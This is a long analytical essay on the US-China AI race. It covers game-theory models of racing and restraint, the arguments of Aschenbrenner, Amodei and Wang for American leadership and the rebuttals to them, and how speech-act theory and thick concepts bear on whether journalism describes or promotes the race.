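### When beliefs about the rival don't matter

The prisoner's dilemma differs only in that a state that races alone gets 5 instead of 3. Racing is now worth 5 − 3*p*, which is more than the 4 − 4*p* from holding back, whatever *p* is. Officials will race whether they think China is racing or has given up on AI altogether. A writer who exaggerates China's intentions is still inaccurate, but has not caused a race in this way, because the officials would have raced anyway.

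*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as the country's own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A country that slows down always loses security under this formula, so it never has a reason to slow down. But this result depends on the formula having no term for a disaster that would hurt both countries, even though the surrounding argument is about the danger of such a disaster.

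The last column of the table does include one. It shows the assurance game after officials learn that a mutual race would be worth −2. Racing is now worth 3 − 5*p* and restraint 4 − 4*p*, so restraint is better at every value of *p*. Telling officials that the other side is racing can therefore start a race, but also telling them that racing would ruin both sides can stop it. A reporter might include both statements, and an editor might then cut the second for space.

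The warning works so well here only because the state that stays out still gets 0. If uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone no matter who built it, the restrained state would share the danger and, if the disaster never came, would have to live with a dominant rival. Suppose that this outcome is worth −3. The tipping point is then a one-half chance that the rival races. The warning still helps, since officials who put that chance at 40 per cent would now restrain themselves, but those who put it at 60 per cent would race. A warning about ruin does less good for readers who are already sure that China won't stop. Vance, who wondered whether China would join a pause, may have been one of them.

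*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller model, in which a state that races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In some cases both states pause, in others both race, and in others only the leader pauses. In a fourth case, called "Trust", each would pause if it were confident that the other would, as in the assurance game. Which case applies depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad a loss of control would be, and how sure anyone is that superintelligence can be built. States act on their beliefs about these factors, and those beliefs may be wrong.

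Writers can therefore encourage a race without mentioning China's intentions. Convincing officials that the winner will take everything makes racing look better to them. Confidence that superintelligence is possible can have the same effect, because in the model moderate doubt about this makes a pause rational in more cases. Roussel and colleagues also argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled superintelligence as dangerous, which should make a pause more likely. They rely partly on open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks.

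### Telling racers how close they are

Governments also learn from reports about AI who is ahead and by how much. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how such information affects teams that are already racing. In its model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. "Enmity" measures how much a team hates to lose. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

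The more the teams know, the more dangerous the race usually becomes. With two teams, enmity at 1 and *µ* at 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 0 per cent if no team knows anyone's capability, even its own
- 33 per cent if each team knows only its own
- 42 per cent if every team knows everyone's

A leader that knows its rival's capability also knows how much safety it can keep and still win. With enmity at 1, it sets its safety level equal to its lead, up to the maximum of 1. A team that is ahead by 0.1 therefore has a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team that knows nothing about capabilities has less reason to cut corners, because doing so makes its AI more dangerous and only slightly improves its chance of winning.

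If the model is right, "America's lead is down to four months" is a dangerous sentence to publish even when it is true, while news of a wide lead might make the leader more careful. However, Armstrong and colleagues studied capabilities, not intentions. All their teams are racing from the start, so the model can't show that describing a race starts one.

They also found an exception. When enmity is low and cutting corners gains a team a lot, it can be safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each team to know only its own. With enmity and *µ* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with public information and 78 per cent with private. It is lowest, at 50 per cent, when no team knows even its own capabilities, but newspapers can't bring that about because a laboratory knows what it has built.

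*Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis from the research centre GovAI, adds that news of a narrowing gap can be good or bad. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is close behind, the laggard will gamble on an unsafe technology, and catching up lowers the shared risk. If the rivalry is milder or the laggard is weak, the laggard uses the risky technology only once it has caught up.

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety levels once and can't react to each other, but governments can watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its plans alone. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium of the kind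 the paper mainly studies is a race. At intermediate risk the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Restraint is harder when firms can hide their newest systems for a while, because a firm that abandons restraint can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Information about capabilities therefore makes restraint easier in this model, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* Armstrong and colleagues found that it usually made a race more dangerous.

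In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh looked at what each firm believes about its rival. Each firm would be willing to stop if the other did, but it suspects that the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin. When trust is high, more of it makes two rational firms less likely to race forever. In one illustration, trust is low if each firm gives its rival less than about a 9 per cent chance of being rational, and high if it gives more than about 17 per cent. Those thresholds are low partly because disaster comes quickly in that example. A columnist who convinces officials that Beijing will never stop, whatever America does, lowers this kind of trust.

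More transparency doesn't always help in that model either. A firm that expects to find out quickly whether its rival has stopped may wait for the news instead of stopping first. Fudenberg and Koh built both models for companies and say only that they might apply to the United States and China. Still, real governments seem more like rivals that can watch and respond than like teams that choose once. *Racing to the Precipice* probably overstates the danger of accurately reporting who has built what and understates the danger of confidently claiming that a rival is unstoppable.

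### Can one article move a state?

Real officials have much more to go on than one newspaper article, so the officials in the game look rather gullible when they jump from 25 to 40 per cent after reading one.

Several reports together can move the officials' estimate past one third even if the officials are not gullible. Suppose the estimate starts at 25 per cent, which is odds of one to three, and three articles each raise those odds by a fifth. The estimate rises to 29 per cent, then 32, then 37, passing one third only after the third article. None of the articles would have done this alone, and the writer of the third is no more to blame than the writers of the other two.

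If all three articles rely on the same remark by an official, a careful reader should count them once and stop at 29 per cent. Readers often can't do that, because the articles don't make clear that they share a source. A reporter who repeats a race claim without saying where it came from therefore does harm that she could easily avoid.

Belief can also reinforce itself, as it did at Merton's bank. Biggs points out that each withdrawal makes the remaining depositors more likely to think the bank is insolvent. In the same way, an official who has read about a race may ask for more money, the request becomes news, and so does the rival's reply. Rivals' moves can affect people strongly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), they explained unsafe choices better than the players' own taste for risk did.

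Each writer can still excuse himself by saying that his own article made no difference. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers who each increase the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice, but who together leave them in agony. Hardly anyone would excuse a torturer because his own contribution was too small to notice. The small effect of a single article doesn't excuse a reporter either, but reporters have a better defence, because they also tell the public things it needs to know.

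A harder objection to answer is that belief in a race may not drive policy at all. In the Cambridge anthology, the historian Lawrence Freedman describes how states can get locked into competitions that owe as much to domestic pressures as to real geopolitical need. If contractors and politicians want a race because they profit from it, better journalism may not stop them. But they still have to persuade other people, and they do it largely by talking about China. If so, the co-author view may be right about lobbyists and executives but overstate the role of ordinary reporters.

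Americans have also been talking about an AI race with China for about nine years, which should have been long enough for some of the prophecy to come true. Yet Rendall and colleagues still doubt that China is racing, though they warn that it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold. They add that Washington hasn't behaved consistently like a racer either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for example by allowing Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. (It tightened access again in November 2026.)

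Defenders of the co-author view can point to the growth of the wider technological rivalry. Werner notes that China answered American restrictions by limiting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024. But China was responding to the restrictions, so writers share responsibility for that part of the rivalry only if their talk of a race helped to bring the restrictions about.

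## The case for saying openly that America must win

Some writers want the United States to build the most powerful AI first, and they write partly to make that happen. They would be pleased to learn that they had helped bring about the American restrictions on chip sales to China. Accusing them of helping to create the race doesn't refute them, because they hope to do so and think they are right to. A critic has to show that America shouldn't race, or that these writers had no good reason to be so sure that it should.

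Leopold Aschenbrenner, Dario Amodei and Alexandr Wang are the best known of those who say openly that America must win. All three had money in the industry (Aschenbrenner's biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) mentions his AGI investment firm), but the view has spread beyond the industry. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, calls for a new philosophy of war to help the "Free World" win the AGI race and survive winning it.

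### The argument in steps

The advocates differ in emphasis, but their shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. The first state to control sufficiently powerful AI will be able to dominate all the others.
2. If that state is a dictatorship, the result will be terrible and perhaps permanent.
3. China will try to build such AI whatever the United States does.
4. If the democracies are well ahead, they will have time to make their AI safe.
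5. The United States should therefore get well ahead, and people who understand this should say so.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* supports the first step with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced than Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He expects them to find ways to disable even a nuclear arsenal, for instance by locating submarines that are now undetectable.

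Aschenbrenner defends the second step by arguing that dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. Robots programmed to obey would not refuse, so a dictator who had them might never fall. He says this worries him mainly because nobody knows what the right values are and free societies can at least correct their mistakes, and less because "our values are better." That gives people outside the United States some reason to care about the outcome too.

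The third step is the weakest in Aschenbrenner's text. According to the physicist Max Tegmark, people who favour racing typically say that superintelligence is inevitable, so their own side had better build it. Aschenbrenner is more careful: he admits that he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and he writes of what will happen "if and when" it wakes up to AGI. He recommends planning for an all-out Chinese effort, but that recommendation isn't evidence of one. More than two years later, Rendall and colleagues still doubted that China was racing.

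The fifth step assumes that officials won't see the danger unless somebody tells them. Aschenbrenner believed that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco, understood what was coming. He compares their position with his own in February 2020, when he could see that Covid would overwhelm hospitals but almost nobody was taking it seriously. Someone in that position plausibly has a duty to speak, if he is right.

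*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes the claim that racing is in a country's own interest from the claim that it is morally right. The moral claim requires that the country's victory be much better for the world. Writers can have a duty to urge racing only if the moral claim is true, and Aschenbrenner makes that claim.

### What Aschenbrenner reports, forecasts and urges

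*Situational Awareness* mixes several kinds of statement, often within a paragraph.

| Subject | Reported in June 2024 | Forecast | Urged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI progress | GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, performs like a smart high-school student | AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and superintelligence follows by the end of the decade | Build the huge data centres in America |
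| China | It can make fairly advanced chips, and in a decade it added about as much generating capacity as America has in total | It mounts a formidable AGI effort once it sees what is at stake | Assume that this effort is coming |
| Laboratories | Their security is so poor that China could easily steal from them | Key breakthroughs leak within 12 to 24 months | Lock the laboratories down |
| US government | It has restricted chip exports but is otherwise slow | It runs some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Start early, bring in allies and run the project competently |

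Aschenbrenner presents the race between governments as a forecast. He opens by announcing that "The AGI race has begun", but his evidence there is that American companies are scrambling for electricity and chips. He expects the race with China to come later, and only "if we're lucky", because the alternative he mentions is a war.

Aschenbrenner says twice that his main claim is descriptive, both times about the government project, which he expects whether or not anyone wants it. He doesn't claim to be neutral about China. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *V. Parting Thoughts*, he writes that "America must lead", rejects a pause, and hopes that some readers will hear "a solemn call to duty". He calls this outlook "AGI Realism". *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the essay makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Aschenbrenner could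 accept that he wanted to influence governments and still deny that he made the world more dangerous.

His technical forecasts have held up better than many readers expected. In AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review*, a reading group that began checking them a year later agreed that AI had "absolutely" outpaced many college graduates at homework and exams. This is a good reason to take him seriously on AI progress, but it is weak evidence that he is right about Beijing.

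### A lead that can be spent

Aschenbrenner shares some of the fear that AI will escape human control. Most people with that fear want to slow down, but he concludes that America must be far ahead, because only a country with a large lead can slow down without losing it.

Suppose an intelligence explosion has begun, meaning that AI systems are improving themselves very quickly, and engineers can no longer tell whether the newest system will do what they intend. A country with a two-month lead would have to carry on or be overtaken, but one with a two-year lead could stop for six months to investigate, or move much of its computing power from making AI stronger to making it safer. Aschenbrenner says such a country could "cash in" parts of its lead.

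He considers a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close. The superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each would still have thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated by building a few more would gain nothing. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country that cheated could win before anyone could respond. He therefore wants to offer China a deal only once America is clearly going to win. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous weapons.

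The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, since a leader in that model takes more care the further ahead it is. But the leader in the model is a single team that weighs safety against winning and acts on the result. Aschenbrenner recognises that a real country's companies may use up its lead by racing each other, which is one of his reasons for wanting a government project. He also imagines the people in charge of that project deciding whether to delay a training run by three months for safety, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen their model, but he doesn't say what they would do.

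A government may also be unwilling to give up any of its lead for safety. President Trump cited America's lead as a reason to postpone his order on safety reviews, whereas Aschenbrenner would presumably have considered it a reason to sign. Rendall and colleagues object more broadly that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes Washington will regard safety as an important goal, while the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" and shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what its makers intended. An advocate can reply that he recommended both the lead and the caution, and that politicians who followed only half of his advice are to blame for the result. That is partly fair, but it was always going to be easier to persuade politicians to seek a lead than to be cautious with it.

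### Amodei's coalition and Wang's slogan

Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" (October 2024) is mostly about how AI could help with disease, poverty and other problems. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* praises it as one of the most sophisticated accounts of what a good outcome would be. In the section on politics, Amodei proposes an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use the resulting AI to achieve "robust military superiority" while offering the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until its remaining adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracy seemed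 to have won.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want to win first and be generous to China afterwards. Amodei relies more on attracting other countries, and he has increasingly emphasised holding China back rather than speeding America up. After DeepSeek's release in January 2025, he defended export controls as a way to keep the strongest AI in the hands of America and its allies. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" and concentrates on its dangers. He argues that denying chips to autocracies for a few years would give democracies time to build AI more carefully. He also wants limits on what democratic governments may do with AI to their own citizens. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi found this "entirely consistent" with what Amodei had said before.

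A lead can grow because the leader speeds up or because its rival slows down, and "America must win" can mean either. Much of the case against racing is about haste, but a country that relied on export controls might not need to hurry, though it might still alarm its rival. Chinese officials who read that the coalition wants permanent military superiority are unlikely to find its careful safety testing very reassuring.

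Wang's advertisement is much harder to assess, because "America Must Win the AI War" contains none of the steps of the argument. It doesn't define winning, and the word "war" suggests that an agreement with China would be a kind of surrender. Yet a few weeks later, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warned that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. Rendall and colleagues quote them as calling a race on those terms "global Russian roulette". An official who took Wang's advertisement literally might accept that risk.

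### Would racing defeat its own purpose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants the advocates that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, then argues that on those assumptions racing is a terrible idea.

If Chinese leaders believed that an American project would leave China defenceless, they might attack it before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three reasons why China might not attack. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing and America would have no need to race either. America might keep its project secret, but a project of that size would be very hard to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might hold off because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and America would have no time for safety.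 The wide lead that Aschenbrenner wants for safety would therefore also most tempt China to attack.

Aschenbrenner anticipated some of this. He expects "tremendous" incentives to strike first, wants America to protect its data centres, and presents his deal partly as a way to avoid last-ditch Chinese sabotage. Rendall and colleagues doubt whether either power would attack, which also helps his case, although they think an attack more likely once an intelligence explosion is visibly under way. But the deal is flawed because once America had a decisive advantage, nothing would force it to keep its promise not to interfere, and Chinese leaders would know this when deciding whether to accept.

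It is also doubtful that America could keep a lead wide enough to matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that to dominate a rival, a country might need AI many generations ahead, not just one. They wrote in 2025 that the main AI companies were at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to stop a determined attack by a powerful state. A rival that can steal the newest model will not fall far behind. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft is a danger, which is why he wants much tighter security at the laboratories. But if that security worked, China would lose its easiest way of catching up, and according to Katzke and Futerman an attack would then become more likely.

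They also argue that AI would have to improve extremely fast to give anyone a decisive advantage, and that people would find it hardest to control then. Control methods that worked on one generation might fail on the next, and there would be no time to invent new ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if racing doubles the speed of progress, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI. Many of the researchers' tests are also useful only if somebody will stop when a system fails.

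An advocate can accept all this and still prefer that a careful democracy take the risk rather than a careless dictatorship. That is a good answer only if someone is bound to take the risk, so the argument again depends on the third step.

Katzke and Futerman use an example to show that the case for building superintelligence first depends on whether an agreement could restrain China. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they should build it. But if an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, they should hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also concede that racing might be justified against an opponent who was certain to race, but they deny that China is certain to race and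 say that America's behaviour affects what China does.

Whether an agreement would hold depends partly on how each side values winning alone. Aschenbrenner expects states to cheat because the prize is so large. Katzke and Futerman think winning would mostly harm the winner, so a state would break an agreement only if it expected its rival to. They treat the choice as an assurance game. With their illustrative payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. They also think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project by its enormous data centres. That seems optimistic, because companies build enormous data centres for ordinary customers, and Katzke and Futerman admit that spreading the work across several sites or finding more efficient methods would make a project harder to spot. The advocates have a stronger case about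 verification than about China's intentions.

America might also lose its democracy even if it wins the race. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over other Americans as well as over China, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. Aschenbrenner replies that the American military could already seize power, and that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have prevented it. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's key officials, and he expects allied democracies to act as a further check. But he also argues that superintelligence would make a Chinese dictatorship permanent because robot soldiers never refuse an order. If he is right, robot soldiers would also remove one of the protections he relies on in America, the military's refusal to carry out illegal orders.

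Some measures would reduce the danger whichever country was ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that during the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither side wanted the other to have an accident. They suggest sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way. An advocate of American leadership could support that without giving up any other belief.

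### When urging a race is wrong

We don't blame a doctor for urging people to get vaccinated instead of only reporting an outbreak. Urging is wrong when the thing urged is wrong or when the speaker's confidence is unjustified. Whether Aschenbrenner was right therefore doesn't depend on whether he was describing a race or promoting one. If the world does need America to lead, he performed a public service by saying so, and a reporter who neutrally described both sides did less good.

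Saying openly that America must win affects what a writer can say in his defence. A reporter whose article makes officials race harder can say that she never wanted them to. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Wang can't say that about American efforts to stay ahead, so they have to argue that racing is justified, or at least that they had good grounds for thinking so.

One of Aschenbrenner's own examples shows good grounds for urging a country to race. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb and urging faster American research. Germany never came close, and Einstein later said he would not have acted had he known this. Few people call the letter reckless, because German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, Germany had stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia,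 and its government was about to start a world war. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project when he learned in late 1944 that Germany no longer had a bomb project.

Aschenbrenner had weaker evidence about his rival than Einstein and Szilard had about theirs. He can reply that when the stakes are this high, people should act before they are sure. If the first four steps in the argument are independent, someone who is 80 per cent confident of each should be only about 41 per cent confident that all four are true. That might still justify seeking a lead, if doing so did no harm when one of the steps was false. But Aschenbrenner says that a close race is the most dangerous situation. If China wasn't racing, an American sprint might help create one, so he can't treat the assumption that China will race as a harmless precaution.

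Publishing the essay at all was also odd. Its author thought that the Chinese leadership had not yet recognized the importance of AGI, but he explained on a public website that AGI would decide who dominated the world, and that China could catch up by building more power stations and stealing American algorithms. He would probably say that Beijing was bound to notice trillions of dollars of American investment anyway, which is plausible.

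The three advocates did not make their case equally responsibly. Aschenbrenner gave his reasons at length, admitted that he had "almost certainly" got important parts wrong, and explained what the lead was for. Readers could check his argument and reject it, as Katzke and Futerman did. Amodei also tied his proposal to a purpose and has since written more about the dangers. Wang told a new president to win a war, and his advertisement gave no reason to be careful about how to win it.

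## Whether describing and recommending can be separated in a text

Wang's advertisement is clearly advocacy, but most writing about the race is harder to classify. If every description of a race is also a recommendation to run it, reporters can't cover the race without promoting it. But a clean separation between the two would let writers escape the charge of advocacy just by leaving out the word "should".

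### Stating and doing

The philosopher J. L. Austin (1962), in *How to Do Things with Words*, tried to make a similar distinction and came to doubt it. He began with sentences that look like statements but aren't true or false. A bridegroom who says "I do" is getting married, not reporting on a marriage. Someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" is making a bet. Austin called these utterances performatives and ordinary statements constatives. Although a performative can't be false, it can fail. For example, a man who already has a wife doesn't marry anyone by saying "I do".

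Austin's contrast between statements and performatives broke down, partly because statements can fail in much the same ways as performatives. If someone sells a house that has already burnt down, the contract is void, and Austin thought "The present King of France is bald" was void too, because it isn't about anyone. Someone who says there are fifty people in the next room without having looked is only guessing, and isn't in a position to state it. Performatives also have to fit the facts. An umpire performs an act when he gives a batsman out, but his ruling may be wrong about what happened.

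Both of Austin's points about statements apply to claims about an AI race. He asked whether anyone is in a position to state what other people feel or what will happen in the future. "China wants to reach AGI first" is about a foreign government's wishes, and "China will get there by 2029" is a forecast, so most people who make either claim are guessing, though they may have good reasons. Austin also discussed "The present King of France is bald", which is faulty because France has no king. If nobody is racing to AGI, "America is winning the race to AGI" is faulty in the same way, because it refers to a race that doesn't exist.

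Austin then started again and separated three acts a speaker can perform at once. The locutionary act is saying words with a certain meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does *in* saying them, such as reporting, warning or ordering. The perlocutionary act is what the speaker brings about *by* saying them, such as alarming or persuading someone. "It is going to charge" may be a remark about a bull or a warning, even when everyone knows what the words mean. A rough test for an illocutionary act is whether the speaker can name it while performing it. One can say "I warn you that it is going to charge" but not "I alarm you that it is going to charge".

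Someone who says at a dinner party that China is four months behind is probably just sharing news. An adviser who says it to a president deciding whether to delay a safety rule is probably warning him, and may be urging him to drop the rule. Whether the listeners in either case are frightened is a separate question and, as Austin pointed out, speakers often produce effects they didn't intend.

So whether a writer recommended a race and whether she helped to cause one are questions about different acts. A columnist with no readers can write "America must win" and cause nothing. A widely read reporter can recommend nothing and still frighten the Senate. The co-author view is about what writers bring about, so a writer can't refute it by showing that her article contains no recommendation. (A statement that changes the very thing it describes, through the people who act on it, has what some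 scholars call a performative effect. They borrowed Austin's word, but in his later scheme the effect is perlocutionary.)

### What readers work out for themselves

Writers also convey things they don't say. The philosopher Paul Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, called these implicatures. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, which means being informative enough, having evidence, staying relevant and being clear. If Barb answers a party invitation with "I have to work", she hasn't said no, but her friend will take it as one, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant.

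Suppose a columnist writes, "The Senate votes on Thursday on a bill to require safety tests. America's lead over China is down to four months." Readers who assume that the second sentence is relevant to the first will think she means that the bill endangers the lead. She hasn't said so, and she can deny meaning it if anyone complains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a speaker can cancel an implicature of this kind. The columnist could add "though the bill wouldn't affect it" without contradicting herself, so a reporter can avoid the suggestion by adding about five words. But the columnist can't cancel the claim that America is ahead, because that is part of what "lead" means. She also can't remove the assumption that there is a race by denying that America is winning it. "America isn't winning the AI race" still presupposes a race, as does the question "Who is winning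 the AI race?"

Reports that are otherwise careful about attribution can still presuppose a race, as Ford and Capelouto both did without recommending one. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, attributed to the plan the idea that American dominance in AI is foundational to national security, but mentioned "the race with China" as a plain fact. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, wrote about Americans exaggerating the Chinese threat, but still took the race for granted when calling China an "all-purpose bogeyman" for people who oppose slowing down in "the superpowers' AI race".

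### Words that describe and judge

Some words describe and evaluate at the same time. If you call a man selfish, you say that he puts himself first and criticise him for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the term "thick" for such concepts to Bernard Williams, who said in 1985 that they are both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". The vocabulary of racing also combines description and evaluation to some degree.

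| Expression | What it describes | What it takes for granted | What readers tend to infer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race | Two parties each trying to be first | They have the same goal | Faster is better |
| Arms race | Rivals arming against each other | Each threatens the other | Restraint is dangerous |
| Lead | A higher position on some measure | The measure is the right one | Keep it |
| Behind | A lower position on some measure | The goal is worth reaching | Catch up |
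| Must win | Winning is necessary for something | That thing is worth the cost | Do whatever it takes |

In 1958 Philippa Foot argued that thick words can take us from facts to values. She thought that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by showing a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. That inference would break David Hume's rule that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. A common reply, modelled on one by R. M. Hare, is that the same reasoning would commit people to values they reject. For example, someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display, see nothing wrong with it, and so refuse to call it lewd.

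Calling a country "behind" also implies that it has catching up to do, which lower test scores alone don't establish. Norway grows no coffee, but no one would seriously say that it is behind Brazil in a coffee race. Similarly, a reader who thinks that nobody should build AGI can accept that Chinese models score lower than American ones and still refuse to call either country behind.

"Lead" is weaker. A country can lead the world in road deaths, and nobody who says so is praising it. This suggests that when saying a country leads in AI sounds like praise, the praise comes from what readers already think of AI, not from the word's meaning. Philosophers disagree about whether thick words in general work this way.

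Even "must" has a descriptive use. A host who says "To catch the 8:05 you must leave now" is stating what catching the train requires, and may still hope that the guest stays. Sacks's statement at the launch of America's AI Action Plan had this form. As the law firm Katten quoted him, the United States "must win the AI race" to remain the leading economic and military power. A pacifist could agree with that without caring whether the country remains the leading military power. In the same White House announcement (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" without stating a condition, so a pacifist could not agree with him without also wanting the country to win.

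### A finish line, a winner and a premium on speed

The Intercept (2019) mocked the claim that China would "beat us there" by asking, "What is 'there,' exactly?" Six years later, Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council made much the same point about the Action Plan, saying that it will be hard to tell when America has won if nobody knows where the race is going.

Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), develop this complaint into a full critique in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They agree with Harding that AI has no finish line, and add that the only way to win for good would be to disable the other side permanently, by conquest or a credible threat of annihilation. They think politicians who want this should say so instead of talking about a race.

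They also argue that moving faster doesn't reliably widen the gap, because knowledge leaks. When OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, it kept its methods quiet. But competitors could see that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model. This is a good argument that a lead is worth less than it seems, but it doesn't show that there is no race, since the leader in a bicycle race also makes it easier for the rider behind.

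Examining the metaphor can't settle whether a race to AGI has a finish line. Aschenbrenner expects AI that improves itself to turn a short lead into lasting dominance. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, and they expect a rival to catch up once its own systems start improving themselves. If Aschenbrenner is right, the metaphor fits fairly well.

The assumption that speed is a merit does more harm, because people can draw conclusions from it without noticing. Hegseth said that military AI "is going to be a race" and "therefore speed wins", which derives a policy from a metaphor. Speed wins a sprint but not a chess match or a drug trial, so he would have to show that military AI is more like a sprint. Companies competing for customers may be in something close to a sprint. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) suggests that people project this corporate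 competition onto states, although for a whole economy AI is more like electricity, which many countries can benefit from at once.

### What "arms race" adds

"Arms race" is a stronger term than "race". Heeks and He (2024), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, distinguish the terms "AI race" and "AI competition" from "AI arms race" and "AI cold war". The stronger terms securitise AI, as Lindsay says stories about AGI do, and describe relations between the two countries in military language. A reporter who changes "race" to "arms race" to make a headline livelier is therefore making a further claim and should have evidence for it.

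McInerney (2024), in *Yellow Techno-Peril*, finds racial content in the language too. American talk of an AI arms race often presents the contest as one between civilisations, which makes cooperation look hopeless because governments can't negotiate over being Western or Chinese the way they can over chips. In 2023, for example, an American general said that his society had a moral compass and "not everybody does". The journalist Craig Smith traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius and wrote of the "docility" of its citizens. McInerney connects these remarks with the "Yellow Peril", an old European and American fear of domination from Asia, and with American panic about Japanese industry in the 1980s. Such remarks also encourage people to treat anyone of Chinese descent as an extension of the Chinese state.

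McInerney collected American coverage in 2022 and 2023 and read it closely but did not count how often these themes appeared, so it is hard to say how typical the examples are. The racial content comes from what writers add, not from the word "race" in the sense of a contest, since people say that OpenAI and Google are racing without implying anything about ancestry. A reporter can criticise Chinese surveillance and explain it by the interests of the officials who order it, as McInerney recommends, without referring to Confucius.

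### A government describing itself

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is titled "Winning the Race", and its introduction begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". In a newspaper, that sentence would simply be a claim that a race exists.

The American government is in a different position because it decides its own policy. When its officials write that the country is in a race for dominance, they are partly announcing that they intend to compete. Austin noted that a person can name a ship by saying the words only if she has been appointed to name it. The White House similarly has the authority to declare American policy, but it can't declare China's. A race needs at least two competitors, so the officials are also making a factual claim that someone else is competing, and that claim may be false. The opening sentences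 don't name the other competitor or give evidence that it is competing.

The rest of the paragraph moves quickly from description to instruction. The description is a forecast that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economically and militarily. The instruction is that it is "imperative" for America and its allies to win this race, "Just like we won the space race". Hume would have said that the instruction needs another premise, that winning is worth what it requires. The government's *AI Action Plan* web page replaces the imperative with "our Nation will win", which is phrased as a forecast but is really a promise.

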